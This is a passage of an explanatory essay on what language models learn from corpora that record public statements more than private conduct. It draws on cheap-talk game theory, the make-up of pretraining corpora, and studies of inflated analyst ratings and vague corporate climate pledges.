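# What language models learn from text that records public statements more than private actions

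## Cheap talk, revealed preference and what a text corpus records

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large collection of text, called a corpus. Most of what it can report about governments, companies and people comes from material that somebody chose to publish, usually for a purpose. Ministries issue communiqués to reassure allies or frighten rivals, and companies publish sustainability reports for investors and customers. Fewer records show what these ministries and companies did afterwards or what their officers told one another in private. This raises the question of what a model learns from such text about actors who write to persuade.

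Economists studied the human form of this problem long before language models existed. Some asked how much a listener can learn from a speaker who benefits from being believed and faces no penalty for lying. Others asked whether people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their own accounts. This work was not about machines, so applying its results to a text corpus is an inference.

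### How a model learns from text

Developers train a model in two main stages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) defines pretraining, one of these stages, as learning to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a corpus of unstructured text. The procedure does not separately mark statements as true or false. The model improves by correctly predicting the next words, whether they are from a court's finding, a rumour or an advertisement.

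Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, released with their data. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then post-trained with example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and rewards. Post-training can change how a model answers a question about a company, but the model's broad knowledge of the world, including who said and did what, comes mainly from pretraining.

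### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what a person or institution says it wants, believes or would do. A revealed preference is what an observer infers about wants or beliefs from choices that require giving something up. If a commuter tells a survey that she puts the environment first but drives to work every day, her answer is a stated preference and her driving indicates a revealed one. Economists have traditionally trusted the driving more as evidence, because she pays for the petrol but can answer the survey for free.

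Choices can mislead too. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which reflect a person's actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Their evidence on passive choice comes from four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after joining, between 25% and 43% of new employees had enrolled when they had to sign up themselves, compared with between 86% and 96% when the companies enrolled everyone and let people opt out. An observer who inferred how much the workers wanted to save from their enrollment would have reached opposite conclusions under the two defaults.

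People can sincerely state a plan and then fail to follow it because they weigh costs and benefits differently when the time comes to act. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who counts everything beyond the present moment at half its value. She considers an investment that costs 4 units and returns 6 one period later. Beforehand, both amounts lie in the future, so she weighs a cost of 2 against a benefit of 3 and plans to invest. When the day comes, the cost counts in full, at 4, while the benefit still counts as 3, so she puts it off. Her plan was sincere, so anyone who treats every mismatch between statements and actions as a deception will overcount deceptions. The same caution applies to a company that adopts a plan in good faith and then postpones it.

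Amartya Sen objected more generally that preference and choice are different things, and that an account of choice has to include the external factors that affect it. Defenders of the current version of revealed preference theory reply that it never ruled out the existence of motives. Hédoin finds that Sen's criticism still applies in part to this version.

An action is the strongest evidence of a person's preferences when they chose it deliberately, understood the options and stood to lose something. A director who sells half her shares meets that standard far better than an employee who never changed a default.

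### A sender with a bias

Most public statements have little direct consequence for the speaker. A message is cheap talk if sending it has no direct consequences for the sender, it binds nobody and its receiver cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a message can still convey information, and worked out how much.

Their model has two players. In the standard version a sender observes the state of the world, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and sends a message. A receiver reads the message and picks an action, also a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it higher by a fixed amount b, the bias, and both players know b. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal:

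receiver's loss = (action − state)²

sender's loss = (action − state − b)²

One might think of the state as a company's true prospects and of the action as the price an investor is willing to pay.

Exact honesty is unstable in this game. Suppose the sender's bias, b, is 0.1 and the receiver takes every number at face value. A sender who observes 0.5 will report 0.6. The receiver knows the bias and subtracts 0.1 from each report, so the sender adds 0.2 instead, and the adjustments continue without end. The sender can communicate information only by choosing from a few broad messages, spaced so widely that the next one up would exaggerate more than the sender wants.

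With b = 0.1, the sender can use two messages, "low" when the state is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The receiver's best response is to pick the middle of the range each message indicates, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the state is exactly 0.3, the sender's ideal action is 0.4. That is 0.25 away from both actions, so the sender is indifferent between the messages. When the state is 0.2, its ideal action is 0.3. It would like to exaggerate slightly, but its only alternative to "low" is "high", which leads to an action 0.35 from its ideal instead of 0.15, so it tells the truth.

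The general rule comes from the same indifference, and Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the algebra. Let t be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals of lengths L and M, with M the upper one. The receiver's two actions are t − L/2 and t + M/2. The sender's ideal at the boundary, t + b, has to lie exactly halfway between them, and this requires M = L + 4b. Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If N intervals are to fill the range from 0 to 1, the lowest must have length

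(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

and the arrangement exists only when this number is positive. For b = 0.1 and N = 2 it equals 0.3. For N = 3 it is negative, which rules out a third message. At b = 0.25 the formula gives zero even for two intervals. At that bias or any larger one the sender conveys nothing, and the receiver picks 0.5 whatever it hears.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Receiver's average squared error |
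|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.083 |

Cheap talk can therefore inform, though coarsely. At b = 0.1, two messages remove 63% of the squared error that the receiver would have with no information. In this model, the intervals lengthen in the direction of the sender's bias, so admissions are more precise than boasts. At b = 0.04, the most favourable message covers almost half of all possible states, while the least favourable covers only a hundredth.

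The sender is also worse off because of the distrust. At b = 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041, but would be 0.01 if it could commit to reporting the exact state.

### When a message costs something

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the same logic with a hiring decision. A company called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and only Sally, the applicant, knows her own ability. If she would enjoy the demanding job when able but find it a strain when less able, she has reason to tell the truth and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, so the claim carries no information. With the payoffs that Farrell and Rabin chose, Rayco then does best to offer everyone the undemanding job, even though the demanding one would suit both Rayco and an able Sally better.

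A costly signal can solve her problem. This is a message or act that would be harder for someone who did not mean it, and Farrell and Rabin contrast it with cheap talk by way of Michael Spence's work on signalling. In their example, the demanding job is worth 2 to either Sally, while the undemanding one is worth 0 to the able Sally and 1 to the less able. Suppose the demanding job now requires a training course, and the effort of taking it subtracts 0.5 for the able Sally and 1.5 for the less able (both figures are invented). The able Sally takes the course because she ends up with 1.5 instead of 0. The less able Sally doesn't, because she would end up with 0.5 instead of 1. Rayco can therefore infer that a Sally who completes the course is able, which it could not infer from her word alone.

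Trading shares with one's own money can be a credible signal of what one believes. Some political scientists argue that a leader's public threat can be credible too, if backing down would lose the leader support at home. Not all published text is cheap talk in the strict sense, because a false statement in audited accounts or under oath can bring a penalty, and a speaker with a long record has a reputation to protect.

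Shared interests do not guarantee communication. If a receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make messages meaningful, and if messages are meaningless, the receiver is right to ignore them. This "babbling" outcome is always consistent with rational play. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd among people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They observe that ordinary listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

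That question is the core of vigilance, the habit of adjusting trust in a claim to the speaker's knowledge and incentives. Answering it requires an estimate of b. Crawford and Sobel assume the receiver knows b, but a reader of a corpus has to infer it from the speaker's identity, position and record, where the text supplies them.

People are more truthful than the theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin concede. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reviews the laboratory evidence, in which human senders reveal more than they would in theory, and human receivers sometimes give biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little.

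Language models also over-reveal when they play the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the state, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for a message. Under ordinary instructions, the typical message was a number equal to the state plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers fell within 0.002 of that sum, and telling the models to maximise their own payoff had a negligible effect. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state, whereas a reader told only that the state is "high" cannot tell whether it was 0.4 or 0.9. The experiment tested models only as senders, and they may still be poor judges of other people's reports.

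### Three faults of a corpus

The reader of a corpus can be worse off than the receiver in a cheap-talk game for three reasons. First, actions such as a quiet cancellation can be missing from the corpus, because nobody wrote them down or because whoever did kept the record private. This is part of a wider phenomenon called reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Second, people slant their statements to suit themselves. Third, records of statements and actions are often not linked. A company's promise may be on its website and the evidence of what followed in a regulator's spreadsheet, with no document that mentions both.

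In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 firms act to cut their pollution and 500 do not. Of the firms that act, 95% (475) issue a public pledge, as do 80% (400) of those that do not. So 475 of the 875 pledging firms act, or 54%. A reader who already knew that half of all the firms act would learn little from a pledge. The absence of a pledge is far more informative, since only 25 of the 125 silent firms act, or 20%.

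Now suppose that journalists report only a tenth of the broken pledges, so the corpus contains 875 pledges and 40 stories of failure. A reader who assumes that every other pledge was kept will conclude that firms kept 835 out of 875, or 95%. Counting only pledges with a known outcome helps little. Even if every firm that kept its word advertises the fact, the reader will count 475 successes and 40 failures, a success rate of 92%. With all 400 failures on record, the same reader would have found the correct rate of 54%, however insincere the pledges were. Nearly all the error in this example therefore comes from the unrecorded actions.

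Another problem arises when records of pledges and actions aren't linked. Suppose a ministry publishes a complete but anonymous survey showing that 500 of the 1,000 firms acted. The reader now knows that 875 firms made pledges and 500 acted, but not how many did both. The number could be anywhere from 375 to 500, so between 43% and 57% of pledging firms kept their word. That range rules out the figure of 95%, but the survey can't establish whether a pledge predicts action, because all 125 silent firms acted at the low end of the range and none did at the high end. To find out, a reader needs records that link each firm's pledge to its conduct.

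The two-message game has the same gap. Someone who sees only the messages will find "high" 70% of the time and "low" 30% of the time. An informative sender with a cut at 0.3 produces that pattern, and so does a babbler who picks words at random with those odds. More messages will never distinguish the two, but a modest sample of messages paired with states would.

### What corpora hold of private talk and action

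Web pages dominate current open corpora. According to the breakdown in *SwaFlow* (2026), the mixture that Ettinger and colleagues assembled to pretrain Olmo 3 is 76.07% pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and 13.57% scientific PDFs. Code and mathematics make up nearly all of the rest, and English Wikipedia makes up 0.04%.

When developers clean their data, they remove some records of what people did. Ettinger and colleagues screened their PDFs for personal information by asking, "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" A research article passes this test, although it names its authors and their employers, but a bank statement fails. The step removed 4.9% of the PDFs then in the pool. Privacy is a good reason for such a rule, but the rule also excludes documents like bank statements, which record what somebody did and were not written to persuade anyone.

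A further filter discarded PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. It was meant to remove low-quality documents, but lists of votes, trades and payments often contain that many tables or numbers. PDFs made up under a seventh of the final mixture, which limits the effect of both rules.

Another part of the cleaning reduces the weight of public statements. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies of web pages and then near-identical ones, including pages that different sites had copied with new headers and footers. A press release that hundreds of sites reprint word for word should therefore count far less than its circulation suggests, though paraphrases of it can survive.

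Private talk tends to enter a corpus when someone is forced to disclose it or does so by accident. The best-known case is the email of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early open corpus built from 22 datasets, including these emails, which had been uncovered by investigators of Enron's accounting. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) notes that email is typically absent from the other parts of the corpus. The Enron messages make up 0.14% of the Pile by weight. A model that learned about internal company correspondence mainly from them would have learned from an atypical firm, because Enron was under investigation.

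Official records are more plentiful. Court opinions have a weight of 6.12% in the Pile, and the proceedings of the European Parliament have a weight of 0.73%. Kandpal and colleagues later built a corpus using only openly licensed or public domain text. It contains British House of Commons debates from 1918 onwards, documents from American regulatory agencies, and about 40 million pages of American court decisions.

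A court decision in a fraud case is one of the few common kinds of document that compare what a company said with what it did, sometimes quoting its internal mail. But disputes that reach a written judgment are a small and unusual sample of corporate conduct. Gao and colleagues also took only the opinions from their source and left out the dockets, the registers of filings in each case, because the opinions offered more full text. A model trained on the Pile therefore saw judges' descriptions of the evidence more often than the evidence itself.

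Other records of conduct are public. Legislatures publish how members voted, and American law requires company insiders and members of Congress to disclose their share trades. Courts release exhibits, insiders leak mail, and governments declassify files, often decades after the events. The breakdowns of the Pile and the Olmo 3 mixture don't list trading disclosures or declassified files separately. Any such material in a model's training data probably came from the general web crawl, often as a journalist's or historian's account.

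### Predicting a speaker and believing one

A model trained on slanted statements does not necessarily treat them as true. Predicting what a speaker will say next differs from believing the speaker, and predicting well can require telling speakers apart. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the difference with a toy encyclopedia that three types of author write in equal shares. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, and nothing in it identifies that author's type.

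Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type and 36% only with an O-type, so it was not mixing the viewpoints at random. A simple statistical probe of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. It had learned, without labels, to distinguish the encyclopedia's kinds of author and predict what each would write.

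Andreas argues that it makes little sense to ask whether the network as a whole believed the A propositions or the B propositions. When the people who wrote a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model to encode one belief about a given proposition. Beliefs belong to the particular speakers that the network models in context.

This is encouraging for anyone worried about propaganda in a corpus, since a model can in principle represent a press office's text as coming from a press office. But the toy authors all write what they believe, unlike a sender with a bias, so their text is a direct guide to their beliefs.

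In Andreas's account of how text arises, a writer has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. Together these produce an intention to communicate, which produces an utterance. Training text contains only the utterances. Very different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same sentence. For example, a flourishing company and a desperate one might both announce that their prospects are excellent.

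Next-word prediction trains a model to distinguish those two companies only where the text around the announcement differs, for example in an article that later describes the bankruptcy. Where no such text exists, treating the two alike does not increase the model's training loss. When records are missing or unjoined, the model also lacks passages from which it could learn to read the announcement sceptically.

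A language model may be able to continue text by a firm's press officer and text by a hostile auditor equally well. But a user who asks an assistant built on that model whether the firm will honour its pledge wants one answer. Which of the two that answer resembles depends in large part on post-training, which teaches the model to speak as an assistant.

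## Stock analysts who recommend buying while their clients sell

Brokerage firms employ analysts to study listed companies and publish opinions about their shares. A "buy" recommendation commits the analyst to nothing, and being wrong does the analyst little harm beyond some loss of reputation. But researchers can compare the recommendation with an unusual number of other records, including the same analyst's profit forecasts, internal emails that came out in legal cases, and the trades of fund managers who deal with the analyst.

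### What analysts publish and who pays

Brokerage analysts publish a recommendation for each company they cover, usually on a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". They also publish forecasts of the company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by its number of shares. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) describe how the recommendations spread through websites, television interviews and news articles. Of the American brokerages whose clients they could identify, 78% served both individuals and institutions such as pension funds.

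Readers seldom pay for a rating directly. Investment firms pay for research through trading fees, as Nathan Swem of the Federal Reserve notes, and most also employ their own analysts, whose findings stay in-house. A "buy" tends to earn a brokerage more in trading fees than a "sell", because anyone can buy a share but mostly only its current owners will sell it. Many brokerages also belong to investment banks that underwrite share issues, organising the sale of a company's new shares for a fee. Companies expect favourable coverage from a bank that wants this work. Their executives complain about low ratings and sometimes stop talking to the analysts who issue them.

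Analysts' ratings lean toward buying, as these incentives would suggest. Malmendier and Shanthikumar counted 121,130 American recommendations made between 1993 and 2002, and only 4.6% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"), the average was 3.76 for analysts whose bank had no underwriting tie to the company, and about a quarter of a point higher for those whose bank had one.

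The excess of "buy" ratings doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead, because sincere analysts could produce the same pattern. Analysts largely choose which companies to cover and are likely to choose those they think well of. A bank may also underwrite a company because it believes in the company.

### Two kinds of reader

Inflated ratings would do little harm if every reader allowed for them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, tested this with records of trades on the New York Stock Exchange. They treated trades of up to $20,000 as the work of individuals and trades above $50,000 as the work of institutions. For each new recommendation, they measured whether buyers or sellers were initiating an unusual share of the trades. The 2004 version of the study gives the following pattern for analysts without underwriting ties:

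| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No unusual trading |
| Sell or strong sell | Sell | Sell |

Small traders followed analysts' recommendations literally. Large traders treated each of the upper ratings as one step lower, and they discounted positive ratings further when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares. Small traders did not discount positive ratings for underwriting.

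In the 2004 version, an investor who took recommendations literally, buying on every "buy" and selling on every "sell" from analysts with underwriting ties, fell 17.8% behind a market benchmark over the following year. The shortfall was 4.5% for analysts without ties, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero after a stricter adjustment for known patterns in share returns. *Analyze this* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2006) describes a separate study of more than 50,000 reports from the 1990s, which also found that larger traders made more money from analysts' advice than smaller ones.

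Small investors may not know which banks have underwritten which companies. Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that this contributes to the difference, but argue that it can't fully explain it. Anyone who follows ratings can see that almost none are negative, and could discount them all without knowing about any underwriting ties. Small traders also responded no more strongly to recommendations from brokerages that never underwrite, though these are easy to identify.

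The large traders' method works because analysts inflate their ratings fairly consistently. A "buy" is still more favourable than a "hold", so a reader who knows roughly how inflated the ratings are can correct for it, much as the receiver in the cheap-talk model subtracts a known bias.

### One analyst, two messages

*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) separates sincere optimism from deliberate inflation by comparing analysts' stock ratings with their own earnings forecasts. An analyst who expects a company to do well should give it a high rating and a high earnings forecast. An analyst who only wants to please small investors and company executives has a reason to inflate the rating but not the forecast.

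Analysts gain little by inflating an earnings forecast. Small traders tended to buy after any new forecast, whether it went up or down, so an inflated one would win few extra purchases from them. Large traders followed the forecast's direction, but they can check it against the published earnings within months, so inflating it would damage the analyst's standing with them. Executives don't want high forecasts either, at least near the end of the year, because they like to announce profits that beat expectations.

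Malmendier and Shanthikumar used about 459,000 recommendations and 1.6 million annual earnings forecasts from American data covering February 1994 to December 2008. For their main tests they kept 34,214 pairs in which one analyst issued a rating and a forecast for the same stock on the same day. They included only companies that had recently issued shares, and only analysts who had underwriting ties to some companies and not to others. Using the same analysts for both groups of companies makes it less likely that the comparison merely reflects differences between two kinds of analyst.

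They measured optimism as the distance from the consensus, the average of other current ratings or forecasts. For forecasts they divided that distance by the share price and multiplied by 100, to put it on a scale comparable with the ratings. Their "two-tongues metric" is then

rating optimism − scaled forecast optimism

Suppose the average rating of a $50 share is 3.8 and the average earnings forecast is $2.00 (all figures invented). An analyst who rates it 4 has a rating optimism of 0.2. If she forecasts earnings of $2.10, her forecast optimism is also 0.2, and the metric is zero. If she forecasts $1.90, her forecast optimism is −0.2 and the metric is 0.4, because her rating is more optimistic than her forecast.

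Analysts with underwriting ties gave higher ratings than those without, but their forecasts were no higher and on some measures lower. They also waited about 36 days longer before changing a "buy" or "strong buy", yet revised their forecasts just as quickly as other analysts. If they had been sincerely more optimistic, or slow to update in general, their forecasts should have shown it too.

The central test compared the optimism of ratings and forecasts within the pairs. For analysts without a tie, more optimistic ratings went with slightly more optimistic forecasts, but the relationship could have been due to chance. For analysts with a tie, the relationship was negative. When their rating optimism rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, their forecasts became 59% more pessimistic relative to their average. The evidence for the difference between the groups is moderate,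 with p-values between 0.036 and 0.046 in the main one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double those values, putting them above the usual 5% threshold, although another way of calculating the errors gave stronger results.

An analyst might also recommend a company with poor immediate prospects because she expects it to do well later. Malmendier and Shanthikumar checked forecasts of long-term growth and found that analysts with ties to a company were, if anything, more pessimistic about that too. Another innocent explanation is that a company with falling profits can still be a bargain if its shares are cheap enough. That could account for many individual mismatches between forecasts and recommendations, but it doesn't easily explain why they are worse when the company is a client the analyst's bank wants to keep.

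The metric was above zero in 56% of the pairs, which Malmendier and Shanthikumar interpret as widespread strategic distortion. That figure alone is weak evidence, because random noise would put about half of the pairs above zero, and the median was only 0.02. The metric's persistence is stronger evidence, since an analyst with a positive score for a stock had a 62% chance of a positive score the next time, compared with 49% for an analyst without one.

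When Malmendier and Shanthikumar also counted older ratings that were still in force, the gap widened to 75% versus 34%. Part of that increase is unavoidable because an unrevised rating is counted again whenever the analyst issues a new forecast. The persistence was almost the same with and without an underwriting tie. Declared conflicts of interest therefore identify only some of the analysts whose ratings don't match their forecasts.

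### Private opinions in company email

Forecasts are also public statements. In the early 2000s, after internet share prices collapsed, American investigators obtained brokerage firms' internal email, which provided more direct evidence of what some analysts thought.

The best-known case involved Henry Blodget, who led Merrill Lynch's research on internet companies from 1999 to 2001. The SEC, the American securities regulator, alleged that his published reports on several of these companies conflicted with negative views he had expressed in private. Hirshleifer and colleagues, whose study of analysts appears below, write that he called some of the stocks he was promoting "dogs" in his emails. Blodget settled, and in the SEC's *Consent of Defendant Henry McKelvey Blodget* he neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

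In April 2001, the telecom analyst Jack Grubman of Salomon Smith Barney expressed a need to downgrade six companies, according to an order of the Alabama Securities Commission (2003). Investment bankers pressed him not to, and he continued to advise investors to buy the shares without disclosing the bankers' influence. *Wall St. deal is finalized* (CNN Money, 2003) reported that a UBS Warburg analyst publicly recommended Interspeed, a banking client, while privately saying that investors should short it, or bet that its price would fall.

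Merrill Lynch settled with New York's authorities for $100 million in 2002. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), ten firms agreed in April 2003 to pay about $1.39 billion in total and to separate their research from their investment banking. PBS (2003) reported that the firms neither admitted nor denied misleading investors.

These emails show more directly than any comparison of ratings and forecasts can that some analysts published opinions they did not hold. They are poor evidence of how often this happened, because investigators were looking for contradictions and had no reason to publish messages in which an analyst's private view matched the rating.

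Scrutiny also seems to have changed what analysts published. In a sample from late 1993 to the end of 2002, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found only 154 "sell" and "strong sell" ratings from analysts whose banks had underwritten the company's shares. Of these, 69 came in 2002, including 22 from Morgan Stanley. A reader who had learned what "hold" meant from 1990s ratings would have needed to revise that interpretation.

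### Selling on a "buy" and then voting for the analyst

An analyst who is pessimistic about a stock in an internal email may not have warned any client. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, looked for signs that analysts do warn favoured clients. They proposed that an analyst gives the same favourable rating to strong and weaker stocks, then privately tells certain fund managers which ones are weaker. Those managers can sell the weaker stocks to investors who have seen only the rating.

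No one outside the conversation observes this message, so Hirshleifer and colleagues inferred it from other records. They used Chinese data from 2010 to 2016, a period for which they had the ballots of the Crystal Ball Awards. In this annual contest, fund managers vote for the best analysts in each of 27 industries, ranking up to five teams. The organisers don't publish individual votes, so a manager can reward an analyst without revealing the relationship.

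The chain begins with a public rating of "buy" or "strong buy", or an upgrade, that the analyst did not reverse in the same half-year. About 95% of the recommendations in the sample were "buy" or "strong buy". Next come the funds' sales, which Hirshleifer and colleagues worked out from changes in the holdings that Chinese funds disclose twice a year. For each pair of manager and analyst they calculated

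whisper-sell share = value of the manager's sales in stocks the analyst rated positively ÷ value of all the manager's sales in that industry

On average, stocks the analyst had recommended made up 30% of the amount a manager sold and 30% of the amount the manager bought.

Funds sell for many reasons, and a manager who sells a recommended stock may simply think the analyst is wrong. Managers' votes for analysts can help distinguish this from selling on a private warning. A manager who has heard only the public advice and disagrees with it should think less of the analyst and be less inclined to vote for them, while one who sold because of a useful private warning should be more inclined to do so.

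Managers were more likely to vote for analysts whose recommended stocks they had sold. Moving from roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile of the whisper-sell share raised an analyst's chance of being a manager's first choice by half a percentage point, a 10% increase over the usual chance of about 5%. The relationship held among different managers voting on the same analyst in the same year, a comparison that removes the effect of the analyst's general fame or skill.

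The link with votes was also stronger when a private warning would be more useful or more likely. For example, it was stronger for managers with little money in the industry, who presumably knew less about it, and for funds that sent much of their trading through the analyst's brokerage. It also grew stronger when the recommended stocks a manager had sold went on to do badly. If the manager had relied only on the public rating, those bad results should have counted against the analyst.

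The votes also appear to matter to brokerages. When a fund's managers ranked a brokerage's analysts one place higher than before, the share of the fund's trading that went through that brokerage rose the next year by about 3% to 5% of its previous level.

To compare share prices, Hirshleifer and colleagues sorted positive recommendations by whether the managers who voted for the analyst had, on average, bought the stock, sold it or left it alone. Each group held about a third of the recommendations. In the three days around publication, adjusted for the returns of similar stocks, prices rose by 1.70% for the stocks the voters bought and 1.24% for those they sold. Over the next 39 trading days, the first group gained another 1.04% while the second lost 1.37%. Buying every recommended stock after the announcement would have lost about 0.45% over those weeks, roughly 1.5 percentage points worse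 than buying only what the voters bought.

The stocks that the voters left alone lost 1.04% over the same weeks, almost as much as those they sold. On these figures, the managers' purchases were much more informative than their sales. A private "buy this one" would fit the returns at least as well as a private "sell". Either would mean that the manager knew something the published rating did not convey.

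Holdings disclosed every six months also don't show whether a fund traded before or after the recommendation. The stocks that voters bought were already outperforming those they sold in the weeks before the recommendation, so fund managers might have been chasing rising prices. Hirshleifer and colleagues still found a gap afterwards when they compared stocks with similar earlier returns, but they acknowledge that simultaneous trades and returns allow other interpretations. Managers also do their own research, so the analysts may not deserve credit for the whole difference.

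Hirshleifer and colleagues tested several other explanations. They checked whether managers favour analysts who cover many of the fund's holdings, and found that coverage no longer predicted votes once the analysis included the overlap with the manager's sales and purchases. Analysts also made more accurate earnings forecasts for the particular stocks that their voters traded, which suggests that they supplied more than general knowledge of an industry. To reduce the number of forced sales in the data, the researchers kept only cases in which the fund both bought and sold within the industry.

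Private communication explains these findings together well. The votes are the strongest evidence for it, because ordinary disagreement would produce the opposite result. However, the effect on votes is small, and the study does not establish what any particular analyst told any particular manager. The market studied also has many individual investors and almost no negative ratings, so the size of the effect may differ in other countries.

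If the explanation is right, the problem differs from the inflation that large American traders corrected for. A reader can correct for inflation by lowering each rating a step, but that does not help when an analyst deliberately gives the same rating to a stock worth buying and one worth selling. Stocks that voters bought and stocks that they sold were equally likely to have a "strong buy", so even a sceptical reader could not have used the rating to tell them apart.

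### Which of these records are text

What these studies of people imply for a language model depends partly on which of the records would appear in a corpus.

Ratings appear in news articles and on financial websites, usually with the analyst's reasons. The evidence against them is mostly numerical and harder to connect to the ratings. Even the commercial database that Malmendier and Shanthikumar used kept recommendations and forecasts in separate files whose analyst codes did not always agree, so they had to match some names by hand. The American trading data consisted of individual transactions, and the Chinese funds' sales could be found only by comparing two lists of holdings. The votes were private. The private opinions most likely to reach a corpus are those in the emails that regulators quoted.

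A model could still learn why an analyst would avoid the word "sell" from news coverage of the 2003 settlement and academic papers about inflated ratings. But it might not apply that knowledge when it reads a new "buy" rating. The small traders had access to much of the same information about analysts' incentives, and they still took the ratings literally.

Analysts' reports might also contain more information than these studies measured. Hirshleifer and colleagues used the rating to represent the analyst's public message, but a report can recommend a share on its first page and describe serious risks on its tenth. Some managers may have sold because they read about those risks. A language model that processes the whole report could find the same warning, but it would have no access to one the analyst gave by telephone.

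## Company pledges on climate and stakeholders compared with company conduct

Company promises about the climate or the treatment of workers are harder to check than an analyst's earnings forecasts, because they often have no deadline or agreed measure of success. Researchers have still compared two sets of these promises with other records: the climate commitments in large companies' annual reports, and a 2019 statement in which 181 chief executives of American companies promised to serve their workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as their shareholders.

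### Counting vague climate commitments

A company can hardly break a promise to "support a greener economy", unlike a promise to cut its emissions by 30% in five years. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) based a measure on this difference in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*. They collected 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from the roughly 1,500 companies in the MSCI World share index. They explain that annual reports are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger reason to be accurate than in sustainability reports.

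To read the reports, they used ClimateBERT, a language model that classifies text. They started from a general model and trained it further on about two million paragraphs from news articles, research abstracts and company reports. They then used it to find passages with climate commitments or actions, and to separate specific ones, which contain numbers or other quantifiable details, from unspecific ones. The score for each report is

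cheap-talk index = unspecific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

A hypothetical report with 20 commitments, 13 of them unspecific, has an index of 0.65. The index measures vagueness, which is only one part of cheap talk, and doesn't depend on whether the company keeps its promises. It also doesn't measure quantity, so a report with one commitment and a report with fifty both score 1.0 if all their commitments are vague.

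Between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments in the reports rose by nearly 20%, and unspecific commitments rose by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150%.

Bingler and colleagues also examined three initiatives meant to improve matters. Under the first two, companies could publicly support the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), or announce a target for the Science Based Targets initiative to verify. In the third, Climate Action 100+, investors press selected companies to act.

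Only the investors' campaign was associated with clearer commitments. In Bingler and colleagues' regressions, the companies it targeted scored 3.6 to 6.3 percentage points lower on the index than comparable companies. Supporters of the TCFD scored 3.5 to 8.5 points higher, although two of the three estimates were no longer statistically significant when the analysis covered only 2017 to 2020. Companies with science-based targets did not reliably differ from the rest. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, a smaller study of TCFD supporters, Bingler et al. (2022) had already concluded that the companies' support was mostly cheap talk and that they reported mainly climate risks of little financial importance.

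These comparisons don't establish that the initiatives caused the differences. Investors chose which companies to press, and a company with no clear climate plan may have had more reason to support the TCFD for the sake of its reputation. The pattern does fit the theory of cheap talk, because declaring support requires little of a company, while large shareholders can put pressure on companies that stay vague.

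### Vague commitments, emissions and bad news

If vagueness indicates a lack of commitment, companies with a high index should do worse on emissions. Bingler and colleagues found no relationship between the index and changes in emissions over the whole period from 2010 to 2020, but from 2017 to 2020, companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions more. The total includes emissions by suppliers and customers, which are the hardest to measure. For emissions from the companies' own operations and the energy they bought, only one of two estimates showed a clear relationship.

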